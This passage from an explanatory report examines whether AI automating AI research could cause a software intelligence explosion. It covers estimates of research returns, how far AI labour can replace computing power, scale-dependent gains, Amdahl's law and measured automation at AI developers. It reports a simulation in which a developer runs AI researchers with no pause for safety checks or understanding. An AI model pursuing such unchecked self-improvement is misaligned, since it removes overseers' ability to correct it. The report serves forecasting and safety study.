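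Ho and Whitfill made two estimates of r for language models. The first used the number of published papers as the research input, and its central value was above 1 and higher than the one for computer vision. The second used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. With continuously compounded growth rates of 0.85 a year for staff, 1.3 for computing and 1.1 for software efficiency, and two-thirds of the weight on computing, r is about 0.96. Neither measure captures ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which language models rely on and which came largely from computer vision. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including universities would tend to raise r. But if computing power is a necessary input that stops growing, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction divides every estimate by three, which puts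 them all below 1.

Forecasters who need a single number tend to choose one a little above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, uses 1.25 by default, citing Erdil and colleagues. That choice is reasonable, but the evidence supports 0.8 about as well, and under the equation progress speeds up at 1.25 but not at 0.8.

### Forethought's case for an explosion

In the toy-model study, Forethought considers what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a frontier model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Early versions might be very inefficient. If an AI had to think for thousands of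 seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Further research would then make them more efficient.

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency had been doubling about every six months, and guess that full automation would shorten this to a month or two. Whether the doubling time kept shrinking would depend on r. They put r at roughly 1 to 4 under recent conditions, partly because the estimates for computer vision and similar fields mostly miss both improvements made after a model's main training run and entirely new abilities, each of which might double r.

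Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. They do this because researchers made their past discoveries while computing power was growing quickly, which let them run more experiments and find methods that work only at a larger scale. But they argue that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that AI could design better experiments and learn more from small ones. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if the number of chips stays fixed, but that nobody can be confident either way.

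Another objection is that training a new model can take months, however quickly AI comes up with ideas. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to put into a more capable model. They expect retraining to delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

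Progress could be very fast even without an explosion. Suppose an AI can already do all of a developer's research, the first doubling takes a month, and r is 0.7. Eth and Davidson set k at 1, which makes b about 1.4, so later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. So even if r is below 1, AI could become far more capable than people before other industries have time to adopt it.

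### Simulating the explosion

Forethought's later study, from August 2025, asks how large the explosion would be. In the simulation, a developer replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. The number of chips stays fixed. No one pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe or to understand what they are doing. The simulation then draws four quantities at random, many times over:

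| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of extra parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last quantity corresponds to k. It is low because Forethought assumes a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, which limits how much labour can contribute. At the median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates far more gently than in the example with b = 1. The simulation also lowers r steadily as software approaches its ceiling. r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, or just under two orders of magnitude, and progress then begins to slow.

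The median of 1.2 comes from a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

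Only the first figure is a direct estimate. The fifth uses the ratio between two measured doubling times for image recognition, nine months and 16 months. The other steps rely much more on judgement. For instance, to adjust for more capable AI, Forethought picks a factor of 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The upward adjustments almost triple r and the downward ones cut it by 70%, so modest changes to a few guesses would move the median below 1.

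The initial speed-up is also partly a guess. Five AI researchers who answered a survey put the overall speed-up at 2- to 20-fold, which Forethought converts to about tenfold for software alone. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the result was 28-fold. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of 8-fold because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the improvements.

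The simulation gives these probabilities for compressing AI progress, measured in years at the recent pace:

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought asks readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

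The 57% depends less on acceleration than it might appear. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress and chips the other half, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would deliver that in one year, without any acceleration. Under Forethought's assumptions, the initial speed-up is at least sixfold about 60% of the time. The chance that progress accelerates at first is also about 60%, which follows directly from the range chosen for r.

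Forethought tested two variations. In the first, the developer has to train new models from scratch and keep shortening the training runs as progress speeds up, which barely changes the probabilities. In the second, AI's contribution builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years' progress in a single year remains about 60%, but the chance of ten years' progress in a single year rises to 32%, probably because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

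### Better AI or more copies

All these calculations treat a more capable AI as worth some number of copies of a less capable one. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) addresses this problem by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

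An explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires enough progress in both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips across more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both values must be above 1.

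Tadepalli estimates capability returns from the rising length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, and takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies. The estimates are 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, even though Tadepalli, unlike Forethought, does not assume that AI has already taken over all the research.

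Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, so a developer could meet both conditions and still lack the chips to test the researchers' ideas.

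## Can research speed up without more computing power?

A developer usually can't tell whether a change to a language model will help until it has trained models with and without the change and compared them. Each test takes time on chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would still have to share the same computing power for their experiments.

Even small improvements can take a lot of testing. NanoGPT is a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, and by March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. When METR (2026) had AI agents try to beat that record, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents always had four powerful servers available and probably ran more tests than they needed. But training times vary by chance, so one fast run is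 weak evidence of an improvement. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, two older models, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests.

Testing a new method costs far more on the largest models than on small ones. According to METR, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a method works at that scale. Other ideas, such as ways to run a finished model more cheaply, are easier to check. A newsletter from Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some ideas also fail on small models but work on large ones. For example, training a model to reason at length before answering would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

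### How far labour can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A standard equation for two inputs is:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- Y is research output, which sets the pace of progress.
- K is the computing power available for experiments.
- L is research labour, from people or AI.
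- a is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1.

The equation raises computing power (K) and labour (L) to the power ρ, takes their weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the term for computing power, so output approaches a ceiling. At σ = 1, the equation becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and output keeps growing without limit as labour grows.

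Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and Y all start at 1. At σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43, and unlimited labour raises output to 0.5^(1/ρ), or about 5. At σ = 1, output is the square root of labour, so a hundredfold rise in labour raises output tenfold.

| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.7 | Output at σ = 0.83 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
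| 10,000 times | 4.8 | 15 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* takes the figure of 0.7 from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval of how easily labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that a similar value in AI research would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. The developer would then need more chips, and AI could speed up their production only if it were widely used in the semiconductor supply chain and probably beyond. On this view, recursive self-improvement could not get far without broad deployment. But Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, and that the true value could be 1 or higher.

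In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what different elasticities would mean once AI can do all the research labour. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1 ÷ (1 − a), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if computing power has two-thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. But progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

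A ceiling would still allow a burst of progress. Suppose software efficiency takes six months to double at the original pace, and each later doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, would take about five and a half years. If abundant AI labour made research five times as fast, the same five doublings would take just over a year. The sixth would take more than six months, and progress would continue to slow.

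Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) questions whether estimates from other industries apply. Those estimates imply that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only 2 to 100 times as fast. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times implausible, because such researchers could stop unpromising experiments early and run smaller ones, which have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

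Choosing experiments better can, by itself, speed up research only by a limited amount. If one experiment in ten succeeds, perfect selection could make the same chips at most ten times as productive. After that, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find, unless experiments needed less computing power or became more informative. Forethought expects experiments on models of a given ability to need less computing power as software improves.

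Forethought also points out that the estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers answered a survey, and their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a developer's researchers were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks.

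These arguments are good reasons not to rely on 0.7, but they don't include a measured value to replace it. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, and it thinks the difference would matter little early in an explosion. The difference is already substantial, though, once labour has risen a thousandfold. With equal weights, output would then have risen about 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. After a hundred-thousandfold rise in labour, the figures would be about 20 and 316.

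### Evidence from AI developers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI developers can replace staff with computing power, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two for the research it wanted to do. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with computing power should then buy much more of it per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change the mix.

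The estimated elasticity, σ, depended on what K measured. When K was raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily substitute for computing power. With equal weights on the two and computing power fixed, a hundredfold rise in labour would raise research output about 35-fold. When K was the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour adds nothing without more experiments.

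The answers differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew enormously. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If the price of a calculation is the right measure, they were probably using computing in place of labour as it got cheaper. But if the right measure is the price of a near-frontier experiment, they spent more on computing even as it got more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

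If the estimate of 2.58 is right and r is above 1, AI labour could sustain an explosion on the chips a developer already has. If the true value is close to zero, the developer would need more chips before extra researchers helped much.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

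The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if computing prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300-fold, which would matter only late in an explosion. Adding training computing to the statistical model raises further doubt, because it completely changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

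Forethought argues from history that a shortage of near-frontier experiments need not slow research. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments at close to their size. Progress in algorithms did not slow down, which suggests that researchers can learn enough from smaller experiments.

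Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments have grown too. A test on hundreds of high-end chips is small for a frontier developer but would have been enormous a few years ago. Past progress therefore shows that developers can make progress without near-frontier experiments, but not that they could do so without making their experiments larger over time.

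Whitfill and Wu's model accounts for extrapolation from small tests to large runs. If a test one-thousandth the size of a frontier run gives reliable results, a developer can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. But a fixed advantage of this kind does not change their conclusion, because it raises the limit set by computing power without removing it. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small tests to remove that limit.

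### Gains that appear only at large scale

Extrapolation is hardest when an idea shows little benefit in a small model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how common this has been in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main improvements from 2012 to 2023, and found that together the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train over that period.

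They then compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, and that advantage grew with model size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The advantage would be 352-fold if the trend extended to a typical training run for a notable 2023 model. A better balance between model size and amount of training data added a further 3.7-fold gain, and it also mattered more at large scale.

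Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ones that became more effective as developers bought more chips. That source of progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. An advance as important as the transformer would also be harder to discover if its advantage appeared only in a model too large to train.

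The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Applying the results to a typical notable model of 2023 means extending the trend by about five orders of magnitude, and the largest training runs that year were bigger still. The study also leaves out most improvements made after a model's main training run. Even at 2017 levels of computing power, the transformer's estimated advantage was about 77-fold. A developer whose chip supply stopped growing that year would have missed the later increase in that advantage but could still have made a very large gain.

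Josephson's team reached a similar result with a 165-million-parameter model. Adding three improvements that work at any scale cut the computing needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 3.5. Josephson estimates from earlier studies that the transformer cuts it 10- to 50-fold at large scale. DeepSeek's experience suggests how far better methods can stretch a limited supply of chips. Under US export controls, it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while a large Meta model took 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, so its success doesn't show that a developer can find such methods with small experiments.

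Some ideas carry over from very small models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's settings during training, came out of work on NanoGPT and is now widely used. METR cites Muon as a reason to think the contest resembles frontier research.

Epoch AI thinks better data, through careful filtering and artificial training data, could also account for much of the measured rise in efficiency. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took about 3% as much computing power to train. Somebody must train the larger model first, so distillation doesn't by itself advance the frontier. Better practice environments might, and AI researchers could perhaps build them without ever-larger training runs. But improvements in data may still depend on scale, and the experiments by Gundlach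 and colleagues did not test such improvements.

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely, even though software is improving faster than earlier estimates of r assumed. The newsletter gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Forethought gives 10–40% for much the same outcome on fixed hardware, so their estimates differ less than their arguments suggest.

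### Human work and waiting time

Tasks that only people can do impose a similar limit. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ S]

Here h is the share of the work that still needs people, and S is how many times faster AI does the rest. If people must do 10% of the work (h = 0.1) and AI does the rest 100 times as fast (S = 100), research speeds up about ninefold. As long as people must do that 10%, even infinitely fast AI could not speed research up more than tenfold.

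The law assumes that every task is needed in a fixed proportion, which means an elasticity of zero between tasks. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61, borrowed from a model of the wider economy. At that value, research can make up for scarce human work by doing more of the tasks AI can do, so the limit with a 10% human share rises to about 370-fold, though reaching it would take unlimited AI labour.

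The human share can also shrink. Using the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. Two doublings would cut the human share from 10% to 1.6% and raise Amdahl's limit from 10-fold to about 62-fold. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that nothing else about a task affects its difficulty. But deciding which result to pursue might take a person ten minutes and still be beyond AI. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste" (judgement about which research is worth doing) as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck.

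Some steps also have to happen one after another. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but do not shorten an experiment whose calculations must be done in sequence. A discovery that requires ten two-week experiments, each building on the last, takes 20 weeks however many chips are available. Only faster chips or better methods can reduce that time.

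AI researchers working in large numbers must also avoid duplicating one another's work. AIs can share code and results more easily than people can, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI labour, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, and if too slowly, progress may get faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell expects automation to speed up innovation greatly in every case.

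### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would vary labour and computing power separately. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity. Such a trial could randomly assign different computing budgets to similar research teams and compare their progress. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for a fixed time. If the number of agents rose a hundredfold on the same chips, the equation with equal weights would predict 3.7 times the output at σ = 0.7 and 10 times at σ = 1. A low result could mean that the agents ran short of chips or that they repeated one another's work. Varying the number of chips as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

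Researchers ran some related experiments in 2025 and 2026. Gundlach's and Josephson's teams tested whether particular improvements depend on scale, but only in small models. METR's NanoGPT study measured how much progress agents made as they spent more, but did not vary labour and chips separately.

Two projects from October 2026 provide tools for studying this question further. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI chooses experiments compared with human experts. One AI decides what to try and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the code. The two AIs have one high-end chip, 40 hours of computing time and 120 hours in total. *RSIGym* (2026) deducts from an agent's budget when it generates data, trains models or evaluates them, and stops its work when the budget runs out. Researchers can vary the budget for the same problem to see how much an agent's results depend on resources.

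None of these experiments measured the elasticity between labour and computing power at a frontier developer. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that the limits on doing research in parallel had "barely been studied", and in October Tadepalli still cited Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results for the elasticity. Only a few companies have enough chips to test ideas at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, have asked these companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

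## Will AI automate AI research before it automates other work?

Estimates of how far labour can replace chips assume that AI can do the research. In Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over much of the economy's ordinary work before it can do AI research. They were answering Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all presented scientific research as the main way, or one of the main ways, AI would benefit society.

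### The case for ordinary work first

US labour productivity, the amount each hour of work produces, has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Erdil and Barnett cite official estimates that private firms' research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they think public research contributed about as much again. Research therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from more and better equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

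They estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. At those rates, doubling all labour would raise output by 52%, and doubling research would raise it by 9%. Some economists credit research with all the growth that extra equipment and labour cannot explain. Even on that assumption, doubling research would raise output by only about 23%.

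Companies also keep only part of the value of their research, because other companies learn from it. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI systems will mostly do ordinary tasks and earn most of their revenue from them. They accept that an AI that only did research would still be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

The rest of their argument concerns ability. A US survey of occupations lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of these, including writing journal articles and applying for grants, required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies of disease. Erdil and Barnett also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classed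 many of them as requiring physical presence or complicated work on a computer.

An AI that could do all of a scientist's job would therefore need a very wide range of skills, and Erdil and Barnett think it would pick up the skills for many routine jobs along the way. They expect several waves of job losses, and a large shift in public opinion, before AI greatly speeds up science.

They considered whether AI research might be an exception, because better AI can improve AI research. They doubted it, partly because experiments need chips, a constraint to which they applied the elasticity of 0.7. They also noted that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated some research work without any dramatic acceleration. That observation is now much weaker evidence about AI agents. According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's new code before February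 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

### How AI research differs from other science

The medical example applies only partly to AI research. Several of the tasks that failed Erdil and Barnett's test require physical laboratory work, such as preparing tissue samples. An AI researcher's experiments are computer programs, so an AI agent can set them up, run them and read the results without a body. The other difficulties still apply, because AI researchers also have to plan long projects, work with many software tools and coordinate with colleagues.

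Many results in AI research are also easy to measure. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A developer can also use a measure like this to train a model, by rewarding it for each improvement.

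Critics of Erdil and Barnett's essay added several other reasons to expect early automation:

- Research tolerates failure. Nine bad ideas do little harm if the tenth works, whereas a surgeon who fails nine times in ten is useless.
- AI researchers earn very high salaries. If an early AI agent cost $100 an hour to run, it could be worth using in place of a researcher long before it was worth using in place of a clerk.
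- No law requires a licence to do AI research, and a developer can start using a new tool without finding a customer for it.
- Developers understand the work, and they hold years of records of how their own staff did it.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (Paleka, 2025) lists research tasks that suit training particularly well, such as turning instructions into code, checking code for bugs and watching experiments for signs of trouble. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and developers can generate many examples with known answers. Developers can also record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it.

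Training a model to choose what to study is much harder. Whether an idea was good may become clear only months later, after several other people have worked on it, so each idea provides very little feedback. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They correctly predicted that automation would concentrate on coding in the near term.

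The ideas AI does find may also be the easier ones. *Does AI speed up research?* compares AI to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to the best algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. But running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because the agent had already found the improvements it could. If AI can find only the easier ideas, adding more agents of the same ability would not replace the people who find the harder ones.

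Anthropic argues that good judgement about research may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that kind of work. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and one other change accounted for most of the past gains in training efficiency that they traced. A developer whose AI handled only incremental work might move very fast for a while and then have to wait for a person to have the next big idea.

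### Davidson's 2023 forecast

Tom Davidson had argued in 2023 that AI research would come first, in work for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. He also made a separate estimate for the tasks in AI research. His probabilities, which assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2100, were:

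| Length of takeoff | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expected takeoff to last longer in AI research than in cognitive work as a whole because it would start earlier. He thought that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already have automated perhaps 20–40% of the tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. AI would therefore already be improving quickly when the wider takeoff began. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened the wider takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

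The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and Davidson said at the time that they were likely to change. He thought that the AI of 2023 could not readily do even 1% of the world's cognitive tasks, and that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive by 2030.

The table describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years. But he thought firms would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, even if AI reliably did what people wanted, because regulation, opposition from workers and general caution would slow them down. He expected these obstacles to be much weaker in AI research, so AI would be used there soon after it became able to do the work.

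Davidson still expected AI to affect the economy before it could disempower humanity. He gave only a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year when it first became capable of doing so. But $3 trillion corresponded to only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% by then. AI could therefore add that much while most workplaces changed little.

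### What developers choose to automate

Erdil and Barnett's figures measure what research is worth to a whole country, but a developer decides what to train its models for based on its own interests. Paleka argues that every developer that seriously hopes to lead the field is trying to automate its own research, and works on other skills mainly to raise or earn money. Paleka expects AI research automation to advance fairly steadily because the whole industry works on it constantly. Teachers and novelists, by contrast, might see little change for a year or two and then a great deal at once, when developers turn to their work.

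Some of Erdil and Barnett's critics also argued that a researcher who spends a year automating one narrow job could instead help build an AI researcher, whose copies might then automate thousands of jobs.

But developers also need revenue, which gives them a reason to automate lucrative jobs early. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares software engineering with writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives about $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing. A developer that cared only about sales would therefore also have started with coding, so AI's early success at coding cannot show whether revenue or automating AI research matters more to developers.

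Skills that serve only one of the motives would be more informative. An agent that handled invoices well could earn a lot of money but contribute little to AI research. An agent that excelled at choosing between training experiments would be extremely valuable to a developer but would have few outside customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing both kinds of skill, selling general agents for office work while working to automate their own research. Paleka is probably right that research gets special attention, but developers are still trying to automate ordinary work.

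AI research could be automated first even if ordinary work accounts for nearly all of AI's eventual value. A developer's research staff is tiny compared with the millions of people who do office work, so supplying every researcher with agents takes far fewer chips than supplying every office worker. Barnett clarified in a later exchange that the essay's main claim compared how much automating research would raise output with how much automating labour in general would. That claim could be true whichever happened first. The essay's prediction about order depends mainly on its argument about ability.

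### Which research tasks AI does now

To find out how much of AI research is left for people, someone needs a list of what the work involves. The standard US database of occupations is too vague for this. One of its tasks for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a list of more than sixty tasks in six groups:

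| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

Epoch AI rated current AI on each task from 0 (no use) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt.

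Anthropic has since used the same scale to describe its own research and development. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI was completing 26% of the work at level 4 by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Roughly two-thirds was therefore at level 3, where AI does large parts of the job while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.

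AI's progress varies considerably across the six groups. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into the same groups. In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, use had grown in every group, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

The *ZGCM-1* paper, on an open model for mathematics and search, reports a similar pattern. On their own five-level scale, the contributors agreed on level 4 for running experiments and for deployment engineering. They rated designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people have laid out. No contributor rated either design task above level 3.

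AI is also less dependable on long or confusing problems. OpenAI found that humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

AI is improving even at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its successor in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The increase is more informative than either percentage, because Anthropic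 chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice and used another copy of Claude as the judge.

In another Anthropic project, agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. With good supervision, the stronger model would perform much better than its weak supervisor. Two researchers recovered 23% of that performance gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

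The number of tasks AI can do is only a rough guide to how close a developer is to full automation. A few decisions about which projects get the most chips may matter more than dozens of routine tasks. Some tasks may also disappear. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers may not need to write memos for one another if they can share information in other ways.

### How other office work compares

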